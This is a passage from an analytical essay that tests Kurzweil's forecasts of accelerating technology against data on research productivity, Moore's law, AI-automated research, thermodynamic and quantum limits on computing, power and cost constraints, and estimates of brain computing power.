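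Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. He was right, though the objection applies equally to the milestones in his own book. Huebner's result also depends on dividing by world population, which has more than quadrupled since 1873. If a history gives each decade about the same number of pages, the count per person will fall by about three quarters regardless of how much is being invented. The same calculation on Modis's much shorter list gave a nearly constant rate per person from the time of Christ to the late twentieth century, so the answer depends on the choice of list.

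Counting patents doesn't depend on a historian's judgement, but lawyers, fees and company policy all affect how many people file. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet dismisses patent counts because he thinks they measure how many people work in a field. He is responding to people who use rising counts to prove acceleration, but falling counts don't prove decline either. Chollet believes that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists is growing exponentially. This would mean that research productivity is falling, which agrees with Bloom and colleagues, but there is no agreed unit of scientific progress with which to show that it is linear.

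Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to get around both problems by using citations. Their study, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It relies on an index that runs from −1 to 1. If later authors cite a paper together with the older work it built on, the paper counts as consolidating what people knew. If they cite the paper and no longer bother with its predecessors, it counts as disruptive. The calculation for one paper is

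(a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, while the total number published grew enormously. This again looks like a rising effort that yields a steady flow of results.

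A flaw in the data produces some of this decline. If a database has no references for a paper, nobody can cite its sources, so b and c are both zero and the paper scores a perfect 1. Missing references are much more common for old papers. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) argues that these false perfect scores account for the trend. Park, Leahey and Funk answered that a decline remains after they exclude such papers. The dispute is unsettled, and the original figure of over 90 percent is unreliable. Authors also list more references now, which makes them more likely to cite a paper's sources along with the paper. The evidence from chips is stronger than either of these studies because Bloom and colleagues measured effort and results separately, and transistor counts are easy to check.

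### An industry that planned to its own law

Moore's law may also have held because people expected it to hold. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, called the law "a set of industry expectations and goals". A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, design software and factories, most of them from different companies. A company has nobody to sell to if it is ready two years early and loses its customers if it is two years late. Shared dates solve this problem, and from the early 1990s until 2016 the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the supply chain had to achieve and when.

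Published targets explain the trend's regularity better than its speed. A target can't make an impossible chip work, and other industries have missed their targets for decades. But the trend is smooth partly because the chip industry followed a schedule, which it could keep only while physics and budgets allowed.

Kurzweil quotes Isaac's view and rejects it. He sees Moore's law as one instance of the exponential growth of technology as an evolutionary process, and argues that computing was improving long before there were chips to plan for. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he adds that the amount of computation a dollar buys rose a trillionfold in a century, with no visible effect from the Depression, the two world wars or the Cold War.

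The first part of this answer is good, because no roadmap existed in 1930 and so planning can't explain the whole curve. The second part is weaker, because the graph couldn't show the effect of an individual event. When the doubling time is three years, an event that advances computing by three years doubles a point's value. On a logarithmic chart that covers a factor of a trillion, that moves the point by only 2.5 percent of the chart's height. Kurzweil's list of machines suggests that events mattered. It includes one built for a census, one for breaking German codes and others for the first space launches. Governments paid for all of these, the codebreaking machine because of the Second World War and the space-launch machines because of the Cold War.

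Kurzweil's appendix extends the argument to the whole economy, which he says "snaps back" after a recession to where it would have been without one. American output returned to its earlier path after the Depression, with the help of wartime spending, but not after the 2008 recession.

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher then working for the European Commission, questioned whether there was one law to explain. His paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traces how a remark about the cheapest number of components to put on a chip grew into claims about processor performance, the economics of computing and the development of society. According to a passage reproduced in *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*, people smoothed out irregularities in the history and created "scientific facts" when they needed them. The familiar period of eighteen months isn't Moore's either. A commenter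 on OSNews quotes Moore as saying, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years."

The looseness has large consequences over long periods. The economist Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's paper, notes that on most versions of the law the doubling time in the data is closer to three years than to eighteen months. Between 2000 and 2045, computing power would grow about a billionfold if it doubled every eighteen months, but only about 33,000-fold if it doubled every three years.

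Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003), arguing, as in his 2001 essay, that transistor counts are the wrong measure. Calculations per second per dollar also reflect improvements such as parallel processing and better use of memory, and they have grown exponentially whatever one thinks of Moore's exact words. This is a sound defence of the measure, but a total that combines several improvements can hide the failure of one of them. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil reckons that computing power quadruples every two years because engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip and the circuits run twice as fast. Clock speeds stopped rising at anything like that rate in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept growing, and someone who had tracked only the total would have had no warning of the slowdown.

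Tuomi also argues, in Kling's summary, that computers improve in response to demand, not simply because of forces outside the economy. This fits the figures on research effort. Chip companies could afford 18 times as many researchers because people kept buying new computers. The trend could therefore slow for lack of customers long before it reached a physical limit.

### Does AI close the loop?

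Human researchers are the part of Kurzweil's loop that has never accelerated. Computers helped them, but people still had to have the ideas, and the number of researchers grew far more slowly than computing power. If AI systems could do the research themselves, better technology would directly supply more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues examine this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026).

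The idea equation shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that their effective number rises in proportion to the technology, so S is proportional to A. Then

growth rate = αA^(1 − β).

If β is below 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the growing difficulty takes away, and growth speeds up. If β is above 1, growth slows down even with full automation. Chips have a β of about 0.19, well within the accelerating range, but Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Neither number was measured on AI research, so neither establishes whether AI progress would speed up. The equation also assumes that research depends only on researchers. AI laboratories need computing time for experiments, and a million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of processors would spend much of their time waiting.

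The laboratories report that automation is growing quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Its own models made those ratings, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities.

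Yet Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from the same month, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. Attribution matters because a laboratory also progresses faster when it spends more money and buys more processors, which is the old way of sustaining a trend. The finding does not rule out a smaller acceleration.

Simple arithmetic reconciles the two reports. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. At 26 percent, that is at most 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed requires AI to do at least half of the work, and writing code is only one part of research, however much of it Claude does. But the same formula gives a fivefold speedup at 80 percent and a tenfold speedup at 90 percent. The lack of acceleration at today's share of automation is therefore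 weak evidence about what will happen at a much higher share, and the share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

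## Physical limits on computing

If AI systems take over the research that improves computers, they will still need matter and energy to compute. In a talk about *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil said there are limits "but they're not very limiting", and in the book he calculates how far away they are.

### From a rock to the universe

One kilogram of rock contains about 10^25 atoms, and Kurzweil estimates that their states represent some 10^27 bits. Electromagnetic interactions change each bit about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^42 changes a second. These changes are random and accomplish nothing. Kurzweil argues that if engineers organised the same atoms for a purpose, they would have a "cold" computer that performs 10^42 calculations a second and gives off hardly any heat. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2080. A "hot" kilogram, with its whole mass converted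 to energy, could reach about 10^50 calculations a second.

Kurzweil expects civilisation to use up the computing capacity of the solar system, which he puts at 10^70 to 10^80 calculations per second, early in the twenty-second century. After that, swarms of self-replicating nanobots would travel outwards at close to the speed of light and turn other matter into computers. In the book's epilogue, he puts the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90.

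Kurzweil's 2045 date requires far less computing power than any of these figures. He estimates that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 for each of ten billion people. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power and people to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's production would then add up to 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains, and he bases the 2045 date on that factor. The 10^35 figure is therefore the one to test, because the larger ones could all be wrong without affecting the date.

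### The heat from erasing a bit

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it, so the gate has lost information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that such a loss has a minimum cost in heat. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The laws of motion never merge two different physical states into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. For each bit the heat is at least

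E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

A computer that erased 10^50 bits a second at room temperature would therefore give off 2.9 × 10^29 watts, about 750 times the output of the Sun. The cold computer, which is the size of a laptop, would erase 10^42 bits a second and give off 17,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so neither machine could exist if every calculation erased a bit.

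Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy circuit design, puts the energy of one switching event in CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all processors, at about a million times that minimum. Closing the gap would take 20 doublings of efficiency. A complete arithmetic operation uses more energy. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, so each one takes 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. That is 28 doublings, but the true gap is smaller because an ordinary circuit erases many bits when it multiplies two numbers.

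### Computing without erasing

Kurzweil knew about this limit and wrote that parallel processing "will not by itself be sufficient" to keep the heat reasonable. He relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

Landauer's minimum applies only when information disappears. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be worked out from its output, and in principle it can work without releasing any heat. A gate with three inputs and three outputs can replace an AND gate. It passes the first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and the first two outputs preserve those inputs. Engineers can build any logic circuit from such gates.

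The circuit would soon fill up with leftover inputs, but in 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards until its memory is blank again. This process needs energy only for the copied answer. Kurzweil concluded that the foundation of future technology "appears to require no energy".

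He is right about the principle, but reversible computing takes extra time and memory. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, study computers that a clock drives step by step while they remain in contact with a warm environment. In such a machine, the heat from a reversible operation approaches zero only as the operation becomes infinitely slow. In the simplest model, heat per operation is inversely proportional to the time taken. A machine running at a tenth of the speed then loses a tenth as much energy per operation, but needs ten times as many devices to do the same work in the same time. This could be worthwhile where chips are cheap and electricity is expensive, but it makes price-performance, Kurzweil's own measure, ten times worse.

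Bennett's method needs extra memory because it saves intermediate results. If a computation has 1,024 steps, and computing or uncomputing a saved state counts as one move, the method takes 2,047 moves with room for 1,024 saved states, about twice the original work. With room for only eleven, the computer has to repeatedly uncompute states and compute them again, and Bennett's recursive version takes 59,049 moves. Room for each additional saved state doubles the number of steps the computer can handle and triples the number of moves.

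Thumann and Soloveichik prove that a long computation produces the least heat when the computer runs a block of steps reversibly, erases one saved state, and repeats. The best block length depends on how much more heat an erasure produces than a reversible move. With room for eight saved states, the block should be 7 steps long if an erasure produces five times as much heat, and 22 steps if it produces fifty times as much. If an erasure produces less heat than a reversible move, the computer should erase everything, as ordinary computers do.

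Errors are harder to avoid than erasures, because heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a bit and correcting it is irreversible. Kurzweil acknowledges this and gives an example of one error in 10^10 operations, which would reduce the energy requirement by a factor of 10^10 rather than eliminate it. On his cold computer, that rate would still mean 10^32 corrections a second and at least 290 gigawatts of heat from one litre. To stay at 100 watts, the machine could make no more than one error in 3 × 10^19 operations. Kurzweil later gives an example with a stricter limit, an Earth-sized computer called Zeus that he takes from the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. He quotes 10^61 calculations a second for it but at most 2.6 × 10^32 erasures, or one in about 4 × 10^28 calculations.

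The near-term case for reversible circuits is stronger than Landauer's tiny figure suggests. When an ordinary gate discards a bit, it also discards the electrical charge that represented the bit. *RENESIS* points out that losing information in present chips therefore dissipates a million times Landauer's minimum, and that a circuit which recovered the charge would save energy long before chips approached that minimum. Such circuits need power supplies that ramp up and down in several phases, careful timing, and often extra devices and area. The paper offers a program that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones. Designers still lacked this basic tool two decades after Kurzweil reported that reversible logic worked, which suggests that the technology is far from mass production.

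### Energy and speed

Reversible computers cannot escape a limit that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin derived from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state distinguishable from the one before, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

operations a second. E is the energy the computer contains, and it need not turn into heat. Dividing it among more processors doesn't help, because each of them then has less energy and runs more slowly.

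Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" whose entire mass is available as energy. By E = mc², that energy is 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Kurzweil's figure for a hot kilogram comes from this calculation.

When the machine uses all its memory, it is a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It must make fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, or it will overheat. Even at that error rate, it has to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits. Kurzweil remarks that it will need "some careful packaging". Lloyd is more cautious and warns that nobody may ever reach these limits, however ingenious computer designers become.

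Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10^40 operations a second if it remains ordinary matter and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^42 is higher because he allows a hundred bits per atom. Getting the results out would also be a problem, because reading 10^23 bits of memory one at a time, at 10^12 bits a second, would take thousands of years.

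The table shows how many doublings separate these levels from two current machines. El Capitan performs 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second at the 64-bit precision used to rank supercomputers. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, enough for roughly 10^21 16-bit operations a second on chips like the H100.

| Level | Calculations per second | Doublings from El Capitan | Doublings from a gigawatt data centre |
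|---|---|---|---|
| A year's production in 2045 (Kurzweil) | 10^35 | 56 | 47 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 | 72 | 63 |
| One kilogram, "cold" (Kurzweil) | 10^42 | 79 | 70 |
| One kilogram converted to energy (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 | 108 | 99 |

El Capitan weighs hundreds of tonnes, so fitting its power into one kilogram would add nearly twenty doublings to the last three rows.

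The quantum limit does not rule out the 2045 figure. A computer needs to contain only 17 joules of energy to perform 10^35 operations a second, about the energy it takes to lift a kilogram from the floor to head height. The time needed to reach that speed is a bigger problem. The chips that the world makes in a year would perhaps fill ten or twenty of the largest data centres, and counting all of them as the starting point removes about four doublings and leaves 43. At Kurzweil's latest figure of sixteen months per doubling, the remaining doublings would take until the 2080s unless spending also grew enormously.

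### Light and the expanding universe

Once all the matter within reach is computing as fast as it can, a civilisation can add computing power only by reaching more matter. If it expands at the speed of light, it fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, the next doubling of that volume takes 260 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Growth therefore stops being exponential long before the universe fills up.

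Kurzweil looks for ways around this. He mentions wormholes, and measurements from a natural nuclear reactor in West Africa that seemed to show a physical constant changing by 4.5 parts in 100 million over two billion years. If the whole change were in the speed of light, light would now travel 13 metres per second faster than it did then, out of 300 million. He adds that none of his projections depend on these ideas. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson quibbles with the discussion of faster-than-light travel but thinks Kurzweil was wise not to base his conclusions on it.

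Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), find that computing is limited even for a civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light. They assume that a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, is making the universe expand ever faster, which carries distant galaxies beyond anyone's reach. The civilisation could send out self-replicating machines to turn matter into radiation and beam it home, but the expansion would weaken the radiation on its way, and at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules could ever arrive.

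The same expansion exposes every observer to faint radiation at about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman therefore count kT ln 2 of energy for each bit, with T set to this temperature. Dividing the available energy by that amount gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole of the future. They get the same number by calculating how much information the energy could register at all, so reversible operations don't obviously avoid the limit.

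"Universal Limits on Computation" (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) concludes that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits the information that can ever be processed to 1.35 × 10^120 bits. That is about 2^399, or 399 doublings of eighteen months each, starting from a single bit. A gigawatt data centre already performs about 3 × 10^28 operations a year, which leaves 304 doublings, or about 450 years. If the acceleration of the universe is increasing, the limit is tighter.

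A civilisation would also have to wait a very long time for space to cool to get the maximum number of erasures. At space's current temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the same energy is enough for only 1.3 × 10^90 erasures. If Kurzweil's universe of 10^90 calculations per second erased one bit per calculation, it would use up the energy in just over a second.

### Where silicon runs out

Chip makers reached a much nearer limit, heat, while Kurzweil's book was on sale. The power a circuit uses is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of transistors was about 0.7 times as long and wide as the last. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and engineers could run the circuit 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor therefore used half the power and took up half the area, so a chip of a given size got no hotter.

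In the mid-2000s, chipmakers had to stop lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, because at lower voltages the transistors leaked too much current when switched off. If a transistor's area halves at a fixed voltage, with the same gain in speed as before, it uses as much power as the larger one did, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. *A multimessenger view of galaxies and quasars from now to mid-century* (2018), which surveys the computing astronomers can expect, says that clock speeds levelled off at about 3 gigahertz because faster chips got too hot.

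The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. The fastest desktop chips now run at about 6 gigahertz, less than one doubling in more than twenty years. If circuit speeds had kept doubling every two years, as Kurzweil assumed in 2001, chips would now run at nearly 8,000 gigahertz, and light would travel only 0.04 millimetres in each clock cycle. By 2005 he had noticed that Intel was starting to put several processors on each chip, and he correctly expected the industry to keep doing so.

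Parallel processing needs more transistors, and they cannot shrink forever either. The 2018 astronomy survey predicted a limiting size of 2 to 3 nanometres around 2025. Chip makers reached a generation they call 2 nanometres about then, but the name no longer describes the size of any part. The H100's 80 billion transistors share about 800 square millimetres, so each one takes up a square roughly 100 nanometres on a side. A single layer of silicon that size contains about 70,000 atoms. On a flat chip, sixteen more doublings would leave one surface atom per transistor, and transistors will stop working long before that. Forecasters can easily underestimate what engineers will do with the parts they have. The same survey predicted that supercomputers would reach 1,000 petaflops, or 10^18 operations a second, towards the 2030s, but the American machine Frontier did so in 2022.

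Kurzweil proposes moving beyond flat chips by stacking circuits in layers, but the layers have to shed their heat through the same outer surface. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. If 75 of them were stacked and all their heat drawn out through the top, that surface would have to release about as much heat per square centimetre as the surface of the Sun. Stacking therefore adds much computing power only if each operation also uses less energy.

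*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far the energy per operation can fall. It multiplies the energy of one transistor switch by the number of switches in a 4-bit operation, the simplest arithmetic that is still useful for AI. A switch needs more energy than Landauer's minimum, because bits held by so small a barrier would flip at random, and making them reliable takes ten to a hundred times as much energy. The paper puts the energy of a switch between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. That gives 30 switches at best, or up to 3,000 with the control circuits that real processors need.

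Wires make matters worse. A chip has to charge them to send a signal, and the charge needed per centimetre has hardly changed as transistors have shrunk. Better insulation could reduce it about fourfold at most. Allowing for wires and leakage as well, Ho and colleagues estimate a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. (They print 4 × 10^−21 joules for Landauer's minimum at 300 kelvin, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the slip is tiny beside their other uncertainties.)

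A factor of 200 is less than eight doublings. Efficiency doubled every year and a half until 2000 but has doubled only every 2.7 years since, and at the slower pace chips would reach the maximum around 2044. That date could easily be off by a decade or more in either direction, since the range for transistors alone covers a factor of over 3,000. The date also applies only to circuits that discard their charge, because Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs.

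### Power for 2045

Price-performance has been improving faster than energy efficiency, so a fixed sum buys machines that draw more and more power. Over twenty years, computing per dollar grows about 33,000-fold if it doubles every sixteen months, while computing per unit of energy grows only 170-fold if it doubles every 2.7 years. If $1,000 bought a computer that drew 100 watts at the start, the same sum would buy one that drew 19 kilowatts at the end. Its owner would soon care more about the electricity bill, which Kurzweil's measure doesn't include, than about the purchase price.

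Electricity also limits how many machines people can run. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts on average, so a gigawatt data centre would need all of it after fewer than twelve doublings in size. If all this electricity powered chips at the efficiency limit of Ho and colleagues, the chips would perform 1.6 × 10^28 4-bit operations a second. That is 160 times Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of all human brains, but one six-millionth of the capacity he expects from computers produced in 2045 alone.

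The next table gives the power needed for that production, 10^35 calculations per second, under different assumptions.

| How the computer works | Power needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chips like the H100 | 7 × 10^22 watts | 400,000 times the sunlight reaching the Earth |
| CMOS at its estimated limit | 2 × 10^19 watts | 120 times the sunlight reaching the Earth |
| One bit erased per calculation, at Landauer's minimum | 2.9 × 10^14 watts | 15 times the world's present energy use |
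| Reversible, one correction per 10^10 calculations | 29,000 watts | The engine of a small motorcycle |

The last row counts only the corrections. A real reversible machine running at a useful speed would lose far more energy. The table shows that the 2045 forecast depends entirely on reversible computing or another way to avoid erasing bits. To meet that forecast, even a perfect computer that erased one bit per calculation would need more power than humanity has. At Landauer's minimum, a $1,000 machine with Kurzweil's 10^26 calculations per second would draw 290 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost about $250,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

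The forecast for 2029 is much more plausible, because the physics of computing does not rule out human-level hardware. At the efficiency Ho and colleagues give for chips in 2023, performing the 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil estimates for one brain would take about 400 watts. If the brain needs 10^19, his most cautious estimate, it would take 400 kilowatts, which is expensive but which a data centre could easily supply.

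Cost may limit computing before power does. A leading chip factory costs about $20 billion, and under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, that cost doubles every four years. At that rate, a single factory would cost $1 trillion in about 23 years, as much as Kurzweil expects the world to spend on computing in a year. Chip makers can delay this limit by sharing factories, as they already do, but not indefinitely.

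Kurzweil argues that the people and machines of the time will be clever enough to overcome all such obstacles. He writes that once a civilisation has 10^42 calculations per second in each kilogram, its vast intelligence will find the way to 10^43, and so on. This may be true, but that intelligence will exist only if the earlier steps have succeeded, and the change from silicon to reversible computing has to start with about the intelligence people have now. Aaronson agrees that Kurzweil's future is compatible with all known laws of physics, but objects to expecting current trends to continue more or less unabated until they reach fundamental limits. The gap between the best silicon chip and those limits is wide, and a trend could stop anywhere inside it.

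Physics doesn't support Modis's ceiling either. He derived his limit of 10^25 calculations per second from growth curves, but a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle do 10^15 times more. Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, fairly objects that Modis never properly explains what resource sets the ceiling. But Culpepper also argues that technology has no such constraint because imagination has none, which overlooks the electricity that computers need.

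The ceiling may still be about right for silicon. With chips at their estimated limit, 10^25 4-bit operations a second would take only 2 gigawatts, so a large data centre could reach that speed. But the circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 64-bit operation uses about 256 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. A supercomputer performing 10^25 64-bit operations a second would need about 540 gigawatts, or 15 percent of the world's electricity. If nobody finds a successor to CMOS, Modis could be right about supercomputers because of their power consumption rather than because of S-curves.

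## Does more computing power mean more intelligence?

Kurzweil uses trends in calculations per second to forecast intelligence. He estimates how many calculations per second a brain performs, then works out when $1,000 will buy that many. His estimate depends on converting the activity of nerve tissue into computer calculations, and nobody can measure that conversion rate directly from a brain.

### How much does a brain compute?

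In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) derived the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power from the retina, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Moravec explains that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

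This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec supported it with the example of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its chess chips at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

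Moravec's figure has also depended on his method. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he got 10^12 in the early 1970s by comparing switching operations in brains and circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

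Kurzweil's 2005 book adds two estimates of the same type. Software that located sounds as well as people do needed 10^11 calculations per second. The regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, needed 10^8, which suggests 10^15. Kurzweil chose 10^16 as his main estimate to be cautious. He thinks copying a particular person's mind might require 10^19, for a simulation that captures the behaviour of every connection. In his 2024 book he lowered the main estimate to 10^14.

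Kurzweil thinks the agreement between these estimates supports the approach. But they are all based on brain regions that engineers had already managed to imitate, and the regions behind abstract thought may be quite different. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 for published estimates of the whole brain.

### From an estimate to a date

Suppose that $1,000 buys P calculations per second today, that a brain performs B, and that price-performance doubles every d years. The wait is then

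d × log₂(B/P) years.

If B is 1,000 times too low, the wait grows by ten doublings, whatever the values of B and P. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated this delay at about eight years, because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He gave a delay of 15 years if the estimate is a million times too low, and 21 years if it is a billion times too low.

Recent doubling times are longer than Kurzweil's. The research group Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It found a doubling time of 2.46 years for an earlier and broader set of graphics processors.

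| Doubling time | Delay if the brain estimate is 1,000 times too low | Gap between dates for 10^13.5 and 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as in Kurzweil's formula | 8 to 9 years | 31 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 38 years |
| 1.7 years | 17 years | 65 years |
| 2.46 years | 25 years | 94 years |

Kurzweil's defence that exponential growth makes up for errors therefore works only while growth is fast. It once worked for Moravec. In the mid-1980s he expected 10^13 calculations per second to be available for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he raised his requirement to ten times the power at a tenth of the price, but his predicted date hardly changed because computing costs had started to fall faster.

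### What $1,000 buys in 2026

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and his formula gives 10^17 for 2026. Whether he was right depends partly on what counts as a calculation, since a chip can do many more 4-bit operations per second than 32-bit ones. It also depends on whether the $1,000 has to pay for a whole computer.

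Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card launched at Kurzweil's price of $1,000, according to Gizmodo, but a memory shortage then made it more expensive. Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) reports that the median price at one large retailer was $1,500 by August 2026. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* page lists 10,752 cores running at up to 2.62 gigahertz. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card can do up to 5.6 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second. The page also advertises 1,801 trillion "AI" operations a second, which must be much less precise.

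For AI chips, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so dividing by 16 gives the rate for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Hardware | Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080, August 2026 | 32-bit | 3.8 × 10^13 | 270 times |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | 110 times |
| Google's TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 44 times |
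| RTX 5080, advertised AI operations | Low, unspecified | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8 times |

All these figures are theoretical peaks, and the prices cover only the card, chip or module, so a complete $1,000 computer would perform worse. The prices also exclude electricity, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes for its own chart of 32-bit performance.

The 2023 forecast has therefore still not come true three years after its date, even on the most generous measure. If the average AI chip keeps improving at the pace of the last few years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 16-bit operations a second around 2037, or around 2042 at the slower pace shown in older data.

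Kurzweil's forecast comes true only if he uses his lower estimate of 10^14, which $1,000 worth of AI chips already nearly reach. Two of his 2005 estimates pointed to that figure, so he didn't invent it to save the forecast, but he had chosen 10^16 as a safety margin.

The cost-effectiveness of chips has also improved more slowly than Kurzweil's formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, a leading AI chip of 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 from 2016. The formula implies an improvement of nearly 800 times over those nine years.

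### A bee for $1,000

Kurzweil's chart of computing power also marks when $1,000 buys the equivalent of various animals' brains, with an insect brain in 2001. Filip Piekniewski, a researcher who blogs sceptically about AI, thinks these labels are decades off. In *Singularity missed* (2024), he points out that a bee can fly for miles over unfamiliar ground, find a particular type of flower and return to its hive without GPS, so an insect-level computer should be able to fly a combat drone to an enemy target and back. In 2024 the drones in Ukraine were still under remote control, so he concluded that the chart was at least 23 years late and that human-like intelligence shouldn't be expected before the late 2040s.

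Drones are a poor test of whether more computing power means more intelligence. Cruise missiles, which Moravec lists among the achievements of computers a tenth as powerful as a housefly's brain, fly long distances without a pilot. They do less than a bee does, since people choose their targets beforehand and they don't return, but navigation clearly wasn't what kept drones under remote control. Armies may also prefer remote control because it is cheaper or because they want a person to pick the target. If drones do lack an ability, the cause may be missing software. Kurzweil expected the software for human intelligence to arrive about a decade after the hardware.

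Piekniewski's new date also requires every label on the chart to be late by the same amount. At Kurzweil's latest doubling time of sixteen months, 23 years is about 17 doublings, so the estimates for insects and humans would both have to be about 150,000 times too low. But computers have not gained abilities in the order of the labels. Language models write working software, which no insect or rodent can do, while robots still find it hard to fly through an unfamiliar wood, as insects do. This supports another of Piekniewski's doubts, about whether brains and computers belong on the same chart, better than it supports his new date.

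### The dispute over the genome

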